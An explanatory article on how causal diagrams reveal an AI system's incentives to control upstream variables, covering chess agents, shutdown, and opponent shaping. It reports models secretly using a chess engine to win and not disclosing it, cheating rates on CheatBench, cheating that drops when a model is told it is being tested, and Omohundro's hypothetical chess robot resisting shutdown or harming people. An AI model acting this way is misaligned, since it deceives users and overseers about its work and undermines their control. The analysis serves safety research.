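# How a narrow task can give an AI system incentives to control opponents, compute, evaluators and data

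## How causal diagrams show what an agent has reason to control

A narrow task is one whose score depends only on a specified outcome, such as who wins a chess game, whether a program passes its tests or how close a forecast comes to the truth. Developers train and judge many AI systems on such tasks. Upstream variables are features of the world that affect the outcome but are not part of what the score measures. A chess result depends on how the opponent plays, a program's test results depend on the computer it runs on and whatever grades it, and a forecaster's record depends on the source of its data. A system that can change one of these variables may be able to raise its score without getting better at the task.

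In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks, so people could get its benefits without building an agent that has plans for the wider world. His example is translation, which turns one text into another in a single short run. He saw little to gain from modelling such a service as an optimizer of the world's future.

Even if he is right about that, the score of a translation still has causes, and the system may be able to influence some of them. Whether the task gives it a reason to control them is a question about cause and effect, and for simple cases it has an exact answer. That answer depends more on the task than on how the system works inside. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behaviour without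 knowing its inner workings, assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Whether trained systems meet that assumption is a separate, empirical question.

### Drawing a task as a graph

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead used the diagrams to work out what a machine learning system has reason to do, given the score its training optimizes.

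A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. Following the arrows never leads back to the same node. One node, D, represents the agent's decision. Another, U (for utility), represents what the agent's score counts, and no arrows leave it. The other nodes represent ordinary features of the situation. An arrow from X to D means specifically that the agent observes X before it chooses.

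Most of what follows uses an invented example, a camera service that reads and labels parcels in a warehouse. It earns 1 point for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Before each reading, it can press a switch that turns on a lamp above the belt, but it loses 0.05 points each time it does. The way it reads parcels never changes, so the switch is the only decision to model. The diagram has a chain of arrows from the switch to the lamp, from the lamp to the label, and from the label to the score. Another arrow goes directly from the switch to the score, because pressing the switch deducts points.

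Adding numbers to the diagram turns it into a structural causal influence model, which Everitt and colleagues shorten to SCIM. Every variable gets its own chance term, independent of all the others. Every variable except the decision also gets a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and its chance term. All the randomness therefore comes from the chance terms, and once they and the decision have values, the functions determine everything else. In the warehouse, suppose the label's chance term makes 70% of parcels legible in any light, 20% legible only under the lamp and 10% illegible in any light. The service is then right 90% of the time with the lamp lit and 70% of the time without it.

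The decision has no function until a policy supplies one. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes, and it may also use private randomness. Once a policy is in place, the model is complete and the expected score can be calculated. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected score possible in the model. One can also intervene on a variable by setting it to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and working out the effects on the variables downstream. The diagram is causal because it allows interventions on any variable, whereas ordinary influence diagrams allow them only on decisions.

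An episode is one bounded run of a task, here one parcel, after which the score for that run no longer changes. An agent's horizon is the span of future rewards that its decisions serve to increase, and it may end with the episode or extend past it. Only rewards within the horizon get a utility node in the diagram. The label on tomorrow's parcel may depend on what the service does today, but if the service's decisions serve only to increase today's score, the diagram treats that label as a feature of the world and doesn't give it a utility node.

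### What counts as an incentive

Pressing the switch affects the score in two ways, by lighting the lamp and by deducting points. To find out whether the service has a reason to control the lamp in particular, we have to separate these effects, and we do this with a nested counterfactual, written $U_{X_d}$.

Computing the nested counterfactual takes two steps. First, we find the value that the variable X would have had if the agent had taken some other action d. Then we compute the score U with the agent's actual action but with X forced to that value. The imagined action therefore affects U only through X. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects both attendance and test results. The nested counterfactual is the test result that would follow if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it had gone online.

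With this in hand, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. There is one on a variable X, in a given decision context (a given set of observed values), if for every optimal policy π*

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa^D\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa^D\,]$$

where $pa^D$ stands for what the agent observes. On the right is the score that the agent expects. On the left is the score it would expect if X alone behaved as though the agent had done d. The 2021 definition leaves it unstated which d this is. The 2020 paper spells it out: some alternative action has to exist for which the two sides differ.

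Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading in an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to the score.

In the warehouse example, pressing the switch gives the service an expected value of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and leaving it alone gives 0.70, so pressing is optimal. If the lamp behaved as though the service had not pressed the switch, but the service still pressed it and lost the 0.05, the expected value would be 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Since 0.65 differs from 0.85, the service has an incentive to control the lamp. This makes sense, because the service lights the lamp in order to read better.

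Suppose the penalty for pressing the switch rises to 0.25. Pressing now gives an expected score of 0.65, while not pressing still gives 0.70, so the best policy leaves the lamp off. This time, the test uses pressing as the alternative action. The lamp is lit as though the service had pressed the switch, but the service does not press it and avoids the penalty, so the expected score is 0.90. Because this differs from 0.70, the service still has an incentive to control the lamp, even though an optimal service never presses the switch.

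This follows from the definition, which depends on whether influence through X would matter if the agent could exert it separately from the action's other effects. In the warehouse it would matter, but a penalty that runs along another arrow outweighs it. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the task contains a reason to interfere, but the agent will not necessarily interfere, because other reasons may outweigh that one. A safety argument that relies on a high penalty for interference depends on the other arrow, and the penalty can change. In the warehouse, the policy changes to interfering as soon as the penalty for the switch falls below 0.20.

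A longer horizon can also lead the service to press the switch. Suppose the penalty for pressing is still 0.25, but the lamp stays lit for the next parcel and both parcels count toward the score. Pressing once now yields 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.25 = 1.55, against 1.40 for leaving the lamp off. This result depends on both the lamp's persistence (how long a change to it lasts) and a horizon that includes the second parcel. If the horizon shrinks back to one parcel, the service leaves the switch alone again, but only the gain on the second parcel has been removed. The incentive that works through the first parcel remains, and at a penalty of 0.05 the service would act on it within a single episode.

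Intent distinguishes the cheap switch from the expensive one. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) builds on a definition by philosophers and computer scientists who study blame. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if a worse policy would have done at least as well as the optimal one, had the variable taken the value that the optimal policy gives it. With the cheap switch, the worse policy is to leave the switch alone. If the lamp were lit anyway, that policy would earn 0.90, more than the 0.85 from pressing, so the service pressed the switch in order to light the lamp. With the expensive switch, the worse policy is to press. If the lamp stayed unlit, pressing would earn only 0.45, less than the 0.70 from leaving the switch alone, so the service left it alone because of the cost, not because of the lamp's state. There is therefore an incentive on the lamp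 but no intent to influence it. Intent also depends on what the agent believes, so the two notions can diverge further when the agent's own model of the world doesn't match the diagram.

### Reading the incentive off the arrows

Everything above needed numbers, which nobody has for most real tasks. The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues can be applied without them. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers fitting the diagram produces it. The theorem is that a diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path D → X → U, a chain of arrows of any length from the decision through X to the score U.

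We prove the "only if" half first by assuming there is no such path. Then either no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to the score. In the first case, X has the same value whatever the agent does, so letting X behave "as though the agent had done d" changes nothing. In the second, forcing X to any value leaves the score unchanged. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal for every value of the chance terms. They are therefore equal for every policy and every set of numbers, so there can be no incentive on X.

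One example for each graph is enough to prove the "if" half, because a graph "admits" an incentive if the incentive exists in at least one example. Suppose there is a path from D through X to U, where the decision D is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The score U then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a score of 1. If X is instead held at the value it would have if the agent chose 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the score is 0. The incentive exists because this change to X changes the score. Carey proves that the same condition on the graph applies to intent.

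If the diagram has no path, the incentive is absent for certain, however clever the agent is and whatever the quantities turn out to be. This is why task designers look for ways to cut the path, for instance by changing what a recommender's score counts. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, the lamp might help the service read some parcels and spoil as many others with glare, so that it read 70% correctly in any light. The arrows could all still be there, but the incentive to control the lamp would vanish. Carey points out that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. He suggests that the proof might resemble a known result about statistical dependence, which shows that variables connected by a graph are dependent in almost every model that fits it. If so, a path would nearly always mean an incentive of some size, and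 it seems sensible to treat a path that way in the meantime.

### Value without reach

Before the 2020 paper, work on incentives in these diagrams relied on an older concept from decision analysis, the value of control. The value of control of a variable X is how much an agent's best expected score would rise if it could also choose the function that determines X, whether or not it can actually do so. Carey's example is a game in which a player earns 1 point for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed, without seeing it. The player's expected score is 0.5. A player who could also place the coin would put it heads up, guess heads every time and expect to score 1. The value of control of the coin is therefore 0.5, even though the player in the actual game can only guess, which has no effect on the coin.

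This notion is too broad to be a good guide to behaviour. Carey and colleagues observe that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program had no way to cause it. They intended their new definition to cover only what an agent can both use and affect.

Two changes to the warehouse show the difference. First, disconnect the switch and put the lamp on a timer that lights it for half of the parcels. The service's best expected score is the average of 0.90 and 0.70, which is 0.80. If it could set the lamp it would get 0.90, so control of the lamp is worth 0.10. But no arrow runs from the decision to the lamp any more, and the control incentive is gone. Alternatively, leave the switch working and have the service read photographs that a worker took earlier, in poor light. The service can turn the lamp on and off as it pleases, and the label stays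 as it was. The lamp now has no value of control and no control incentive either. (The light at the time of the photographs is another variable. Better light back then would have helped, but nothing the service does now can reach it.)

| Arrangement | Best expected score | Best score if the service could set the lamp for free | Value of control | Control incentive on the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
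| Switch costs 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Switch costs 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Timer lights the lamp half the time | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No |
| Photographs stored beforehand | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | No |

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram admits value of control for X if and only if a directed path runs from X to the score once you delete every arrow that carries useless information into the decision. Suppose the service can see a wall clock that has nothing to do with parcels. Without the deletion, the clock would pass the test, because a chain of arrows runs from it to the decision and on to the score. But an optimal policy can ignore the clock, so there is nothing to gain from setting it. The test for a control incentive needs no deletion, because its path starts at the decision and can never return there in a graph without loops.

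The timer and the stored photographs give a task designer different kinds of safety. With the timer, the service cannot affect the lamp but would still benefit from controlling it. If a later version gains another way to affect the lamp, such as a maintenance request, the incentive comes back. With stored photographs, the service has nothing to gain from the lamp even though it can control it. Making the service more capable does not change that unless the added capability opens a new route from the lamp to the score.

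### Means and side effects

An agent can change a variable a great deal without having any incentive to control it. Suppose the warehouse lamp also warms a nearby packing bench. With the cheap switch, every optimal policy lights the lamp and so heats the bench. But no arrow leads from the bench's temperature to the label or the score. If the bench were held at the temperature it would have had with the lamp off, the service's expected score would still be 0.85. The warmth is a side effect of using the lamp as a means to a higher score, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects from their definition.

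Carey's thesis defines a broader concept that covers them, the impact incentive. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have left it. The graph allows such an incentive if the variable and the score are both downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from the variable to the score. The bench and the lamp both meet this condition.

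An agent that uses a variable as a means has reason to push it in whichever direction serves its objective, and to keep pushing if something gets in the way. The service has no reason to work against a fan that cools the bench, but it may have a reason to remove a shade fitted over the lamp, if it is able to. A worker can still be burned on the bench despite the absence of a path, because removing a control incentive does not protect a variable from accidental damage.

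The obvious remedy is to deduct points when the bench gets hot. The temperature then affects the score, so a path runs from the decision through the temperature to U, and the service has a control incentive on the variable its designers hoped to protect. Carey notes that penalties of this type have this effect in general. The service is no longer indifferent to the temperature and has reason to hold it near the baseline, which may be exactly what the designers want.

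### Where the method runs out

The theorem takes the graph as given, so its conclusions can be wrong if the graph is wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept this as a general limit of causal models, but say it matters less here because many of the arrows follow from choices the designers of the agent and its score made. That is fair for arrows near the score, but less reassuring for upstream variables, which often belong to someone else.

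Observing the agent may not settle the matter either. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives two diagrams that predict the same outcomes for every policy, though only one has the arrow from X to the score. Suppose the warehouse lamp is lit when the service presses the switch and at no other time. Records of presses and labels will show that pressing goes with better labels, but not whether the light helps or whether pressing the switch steadies the camera and the light does nothing. There is a control incentive on the lamp only if the light helps. To find out whether it does, somebody has to interfere with the lamp itself, for example by unscrewing the bulb.

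A causal diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The diagram of the warehouse is the same whether the lamp raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 or from 0.700 to 0.701. Many tasks have paths through the opponent, the computer and the grader all at once, and working out which path an agent would gain most by following requires numbers as well as arrows.

Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relations that change as events unfold, because their variables and arrows are fixed. If the warehouse has a lamp only on days when the service has ordered one, the lamp's state is a variable only on those days. Carey suggests that a tree of possible histories, like those used in game theory, describes such a world better, though the simple test for paths does not apply to trees in its current form.

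Whether a diagram shows a control incentive can also depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a common training method in which a system learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system, acting to increase reward, it has a control incentive on the next state of the world, because its action affects that state and that state affects the reward. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, its score is the estimate. The diagram then has no arrow from the next state to the estimate, so the incentive disappears and any effect on the world becomes a side effect. Yet the system is physically the same under both descriptions, and its influence on the world is just as finely tuned to reward. A missing path is therefore good evidence against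 such influence only if the diagram includes the process that produced the numbers the agent is maximizing. Carey leaves open how to choose the boundary in general.

Finally, the theorem covers only a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that one decision is enough to represent learning from labelled examples or one-step choices with a reward. It can even represent a task with many steps, if the choice of the entire policy is treated as the decision. They acknowledge in the working group's essay that one then can't tell which step an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to study one step at a time and hold the policy at all the other steps constant.

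When the other steps are held constant, whether the agent has a control incentive can depend on the values they are held at. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. If the agent has dialled 9 for the first digit, its second choice decides whether the lock opens, so there is a control incentive on the second dial. If it has dialled 8, the second dial makes no difference. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that hold under all optimal policies, under some optimal policy, under every policy, or under at least one policy. He shows that the simple test can still rule incentives out. If every decision except the one of interest is turned into an ordinary variable and there is no path, none of the four versions is present. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the underlying models to decisions that recur over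 time, with a discount on later rewards and limits on what the agent remembers.

Tasks with more than one agent are harder to analyze because people and programs adapt to each other. A single-agent diagram treats an adversary as part of the environment, with a fixed policy, which is often the wrong assumption. An adversary who knows that a player has gained extra information may play more cautiously, and the player can end up worse off for having it.

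## A chess program and its opponent

A chess engine that prints moves, a robot with an arm and a language model at a computer terminal could all have the task of winning at chess, with a score of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. They differ in what else they can do. A diagram with a single agent can represent any of them if the opponent has a fixed way of playing, an assumption that excludes opponents that change how they play between games.

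### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a talk in Memphis in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Another speaker had just discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that a chess robot could be dangerous too, unless its designers were very careful.

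He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it was built with neural networks, logical rules or anything else. Suppose a robot's goal is to win chess games. It can't win any while it is off. If it can model the future effects of its actions, it can work this out, which gives it a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

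A longer version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), scores the robot on how many games it wins against good players. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, Omohundro argues, it has a reason to kill that person, since the score doesn't penalize murder. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it also has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced each step to a single "if" sentence.

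The "if" sentences seem sound, but a chess robot has to meet their conditions. Its model of the world has to include the fact that people can unplug it, it needs some action that would stop them, and its score has to drop if they do unplug it.

In his talk, Omohundro tries to fill part of this gap by appealing to self-improvement. He takes a theorem from economics to show that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as though it were maximizing an expected score. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles. He expects that a system able to rewrite itself would find and remove such faults until it was nearly a perfect maximizer. He thought this applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all the ones at the conference. But the argument assumes that the system can rewrite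 itself, which is already an action outside the game of chess.

### Broersen's objection

Jan Broersen disputed this point in 2018 in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post for the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems. He doubts that current programs have goals as people do, but he doesn't object to researchers talking that way if they find it useful. His main objection is about the search space, the set of possibilities a program looks through. The designers of a chess program define this space as the game of chess, and the goal of winning has meaning only within it. Robbing a bank isn't a chess move, so it is neither good nor bad within that space, and more computing power would never lead the program to consider it.

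Broersen argues that it begs the question to assume that the designers let the program consider actions outside the game, because we would then expect it to find the tactics that Omohundro describes. He imagines a military drone that can identify and kill combatants and is later taught to play chess. He writes that we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

The two men agree about the drone but disagree about whether an ordinary chess program could ever become like it. Broersen's objection combines two safeguards, and a program can have one without the other. The first is that the program searches only through chess moves, and the second is that it can't do anything except make chess moves. An old-fashioned engine connected to a terminal would have only the first, because it could type other commands but would never search for them. A very knowledgeable system that could only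 print moves would have the second. Its score might depend on things outside the game, such as a power cut at the opponent's house, and its knowledge might even include this fact, but it couldn't cause the power cut.

### Three diagrams of the same game

The pure engine's decision is its next move, and its diagram has one main chain:

engine's move → position → opponent's reply → result

Carey and colleagues open their paper with a chess player's incentive to capture the opponent's queen, which fits this chain. A chess engine can also have an incentive to control the opponent's reply. Suppose the engine can attack, after which this opponent makes a mistake 40% of the time, or play a quiet move, after which the opponent makes a mistake 10% of the time. With either move, the engine wins 90% of the games in which the opponent makes a mistake and 50% of the others. Attacking gives an expected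 score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the engine attacked but the opponent replied as though it had played the quiet move, the expected score would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. Because the two scores differ, the engine has a control incentive on the reply. This is not a concern, since influencing the other player's moves is a large part of playing chess.

The engine has no incentive to control the opponent's health or software. Both can affect the opponent's replies, and through them the result, but no arrow leads from the engine's move to either. For example, the engine would benefit from a virus on the opponent's computer, but it has no incentive to control whether there is one.

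This diagram is slightly idealized. Some positions tire human players more than others, so against a person there is a weak path from the engine's moves through the opponent's fatigue to the result. An engine trained on enough games against people might learn to use this path, though it could do so only by making legal moves.

The engine has no control incentive on the immediate resignation that Carey and colleagues use as their example, because it can't cause a resignation before it has made a move. A resignation on move 40 is a different variable, which the engine can influence because good moves put the opponent in hopeless positions, where many players resign. There is therefore a path from the engine's moves through the later resignation, and the engine has an incentive to cause it by playing well. Both resignations would count under the older notion of value of control.

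The same score could be given to a robot with an arm that plays against a human. The robot decides how to move its arm, which can affect the pieces, the clock, the power cable and the opponent. Each of these can affect the result, so the diagram has a path through each one. A more careful definition of winning would not necessarily help. If the rules still award the game to the robot when its opponent is too badly hurt to continue, the path through the opponent's health remains.

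The robot's incentive to resist being switched off also depends on how many games its score counts. Suppose it wins 60% of its games, a roboticist plans to unplug it after the first of ten, and its arm can block her. If the score counts wins in all ten games, blocking her raises the expected total from 0.6 to 6. If it counts only the first game, the expected score is 0.6 whether or not she unplugs the robot afterwards, so the robot has no incentive to stop her. But if she reaches for the plug during the first game, and losing power means losing the game, the robot does have an incentive to stop her. Omohundro's robot is like the one scored on all ten games. Scoring it on one game at a time would remove its reason to resist a shutdown between games, but it would still have a reason to jog its opponent's elbow during a game.

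The robot will not necessarily find these paths. If its training covered only picking up pieces and putting them down, it might never try anything else. Omohundro's conclusion that the robot will act on the incentive depends on his premise that it can model the effects of its actions.

A language model at a terminal acts by entering commands. One command sends a move to the game, while others may read files, run programs or contact other services on the machine. If the opponent is a program on the same machine, the model may be able to influence the result through the opponent's software, the game record or any chess engine it can consult. It can't affect a human opponent's health unless the terminal is connected to something that can.

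Developers give models terminals because terminals are useful for many kinds of work, and people then ask some of these models to play chess. Broersen was right that Omohundro's conclusion is less surprising once the search space is wide. But many real systems now have a wide search space, so we can test whether they use the additional paths.

### What language models have done

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a chess engine and found that some interfered with the game instead of playing it. Critics replied that the models had not clearly broken any rule, because the instructions didn't forbid interference. Later experiments have tried to distinguish whether models are willing to cheat or misunderstand the task.

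Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs published a chess test for AI models in September 2026. According to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026), the model plays White against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. The prompt describes the game as a test of the model's own chess ability, and only a win earns credit. The model can run commands, and the machine hosts a service that uses Stockfish to recommend moves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the service in 18 of 20 games.

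Hoang (2026) repeated the test in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed the engine's help in its final output.

Asking the opponent's engine for advice is milder than tampering with the opponent, because it improves the model's own moves and leaves the opponent's play unchanged. Someone who just wanted to win a game might welcome the help. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve with experience, describes two games that GPT-5.6 Sol played as Black against Stockfish at skill level 8 out of 20. In the earlier game, the model chose each move by hand, lost a pawn and then lost the game. In the later one, it used a chess engine it had written, which chose every move and gave checkmate on move 42. The later game followed much the same causal path as Hoang's games, from a command to a program's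 advice to a win. But here the model was using its own engine in a setting that let it build tools, and a causal diagram doesn't show which paths a player is allowed to use.

Making that clearer in the prompt has a large effect. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games. Hoang then tried 41 variations to find the smallest change that would work. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten, although Astra lost nine of the ten. None of these versions explicitly prohibited the engine. Hoang concludes that the original task was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability.

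That is a fair defence against the charge that Astra knowingly broke a rule, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on the model. As Brendan Long points out in a comment on Hoang's post, an experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, but a user needs to know which will work before making the request. The rewording also left the engine on the machine, where it could still be used to get a higher score.

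In a small pilot, echohive put a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity, which didn't mention chess engines, before the original prompt. Astra used the engine in 3 of 10 games without the agreement and in none of the 10 games with it, all of which it lost. This is too few games to show that the agreement made the difference. Even without the agreement, Astra used the engine less often than in Hoang's experiment, where it did so in 20 of 20 games on the same task. The two experiments used different software to run the model and different reasoning settings, so the prompt isn't the only thing that affects how often Astra uses the engine.

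*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents on ten kinds of task, including board games. In the board games, the agent had to win at chess or Go against another model, starting from a favourable position, and could find a file revealing how to reach a game engine. Any attempt to call the engine, even a failed one, counted as cheating.

| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
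|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use the engine, but it cheated in every run of several other kinds of task, so good behaviour at chess and Go is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Cheating rates in the board games also depended on the software running the agent. When Phan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's own software with a general-purpose alternative, Astra's rate rose from 25% to 57.5%, while the same kind of switch lowered Kimi K3's. Cheating also fell sharply when they replaced a sentence in Valentine's version of the prompt about beating the best chess algorithms with one about showing chess ability with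 other players.

Similar behaviour has been reported outside board games. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that Astra tried to gain an advantage in that strategy game by using a human-written bot.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, seems to take far fewer shortcuts, but its results are harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark that wasn't specific to chess, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These tentative results, from a few days' work, suggest that a low rate in an obvious test may not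 carry over to ordinary use.

### Limiting the available actions

The engine, the robot and the terminal model can all be scored the same way, but the robot and the terminal model have incentives that the engine lacks because their decisions can affect more of the world. One way to avoid these incentives is therefore to limit what the system can do, without changing what counts as winning.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has language models compete at chess. On each turn, the model receives the position and the moves so far as text, and has to return one move. The environment checks that the move is legal. After an illegal move, the model gets up to three more tries, and a fourth failure loses the game. The model has no tools, so it can't look up moves in Stockfish, no matter how the prompt describes the purpose of the game. These models are much more general than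 a chess engine, but their diagram is close to the engine's.

In his talk, Omohundro argued against relying on barriers to stop a system from improving itself, such as blocking access to its own code, because he expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. This is a serious worry at a terminal, where the remaining commands may provide a way around the restrictions. It is less serious when the interface lets through only one legal chess move, because getting around the barrier would require some other action. But the designers have to be right about the interface, since a strangely formatted move that could crash the program reading it would give the system a path to that program that their diagram left out.

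Restricting a model to legal moves also protects opponents much less in some games than in chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had models play Werewolf, where eight players talk and vote on whom to eliminate while two secret werewolves try to avoid detection. A werewolf has a reason to deceive the other players, and the rules allow it. The restriction therefore leaves the model with an incentive to control what the other players believe, and it would not protect human players from manipulation.

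Restricting a system's actions can also make it less useful. A moves-only interface would have kept GPT-5.6 Sol from using the engine it wrote and Astra from using Stockfish. That is a small loss in chess, where strong engines already exist. But a model used to write and test software needs to run commands, and some of those commands may also give it access to the tests.

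## Opponents that learn from one game to the next

In the chess diagrams, the opponent had a fixed way of playing, but many opponents change how they play. A person studies the games she lost, and a program may update its strategy after every game by training on it. The agent's play in one game then affects how its opponent plays the next.

Take two games in a row, and treat the agent's play in the first as its decision. The decision has two chains of effects:

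play in game 1 → result of game 1

play in game 1 → opponent's strategy in game 2 → result of game 2

Any change the agent makes to the opponent's strategy in game 1 carries over to game 2 and can affect its result. If the agent's score counts only game 1, the diagram has no path from the opponent's later strategy to the score. The agent then has no incentive to control that strategy, however clever the agent is, although its play may still change the strategy as a side effect. If the score counts both games, a path runs from the agent's decision in game 1, through the opponent's later strategy and the result of game 2, to the score. The diagram then allows for an incentive to control the strategy.

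An agent can play many games without acquiring this incentive, as long as it chooses each action only to improve its score in the current game. Developers can violate this condition unintentionally, because some training procedures optimize over a longer period than their stated objective covers.

### How horizon and persistence combine

How much the agent gains by influencing its opponent depends on the game's payoffs, which are simple in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. A player therefore loses 1 more point by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but loses 2 fewer points if the opponent cooperates, whichever move the player makes.

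Now let the players meet repeatedly, with one choice per game and an opponent that updates after each game. Cooperating today costs the agent c = 1 point. Suppose it also makes the opponent more likely to cooperate later, by 15 percentage points at full strength, which is worth b = 0.3 points. If a fraction r of this effect survives from each game to the next, the agent gains br in the next game, br² in the one after that, and so on. When the score counts H later games, the sacrifice pays if

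$$b\,(r + r^2 + \dots + r^H) > c$$

Here H is the agent's horizon beyond the current game, and r measures persistence. If r = 0.9, the gains over four later games total 0.93, which is less than the agent loses by cooperating. A fifth game brings the total to 1.11, which exceeds that loss. If r = 0.5, the total stays below 0.3 however many games count, so cooperating never yields a net gain.

A longer horizon can't always make up for low persistence. As the number of later games grows, the total gain approaches br/(1 − r), which exceeds c only if r is greater than c/(b + c), or about 0.77 in this example. Just above that threshold, at r = 0.8, the agent needs nine later games for the gain to exceed c. Discounting has the same effect as faster fading. If the agent values each further game at 0.9 times the one before, and r is also 0.9, the effective rate is 0.81 and the agent needs eight later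 games instead of five.

The causal diagram looks the same in all these cases. It has a path whenever the score counts at least one later game and some of the effect survives, but the path's strength has to be calculated separately. Even at r = 0.5 the agent has a control incentive, but acting on it would lower the agent's total score, as with the expensive lamp switch. A designer can remove the path by setting H to zero, so that only the current game counts toward the score, or by setting r to zero, for instance by restoring the opponent to its original state before each game.

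In this game, whether an agent that has influenced its opponent to cooperate will cooperate in return or exploit the opponent depends on how the opponent learns. The opponent's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent whether the agent cooperates or defects. Once the opponent is cooperating, the agent would earn 1 more point per game by defecting, unless that made the opponent less cooperative again.

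### The first opponent-shaping algorithms

According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a typical agent in a multi-agent setting learns to improve its own policy without considering how its actions will affect what the other agents learn. An agent that uses opponent shaping chooses its actions to steer that learning.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA. Their players play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each game. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The players adjust these probabilities between games.

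A naive learner takes a small step in the direction that would most improve its score if the other player's policy stayed the same. A LOLA learner also works out the step that a naive opponent is about to take, and aims for a high score after that step. If θ¹ and θ² are the two policies and V¹ and V² are the players' expected scores, its update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

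where δ and η set the step sizes. A naive learner's update lacks the last term. That term multiplies two quantities: how much a change in the opponent's policy would help the agent, and how much the agent's policy alters the direction in which the opponent learns. They correspond to the two halves of the path in the causal diagram, from the opponent's strategy to the score and from the decision to the opponent's strategy. If either is zero, the term vanishes and the agent learns naively.

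Two naive learners defected almost all the time and averaged −1.98 points per round. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation. They mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves.

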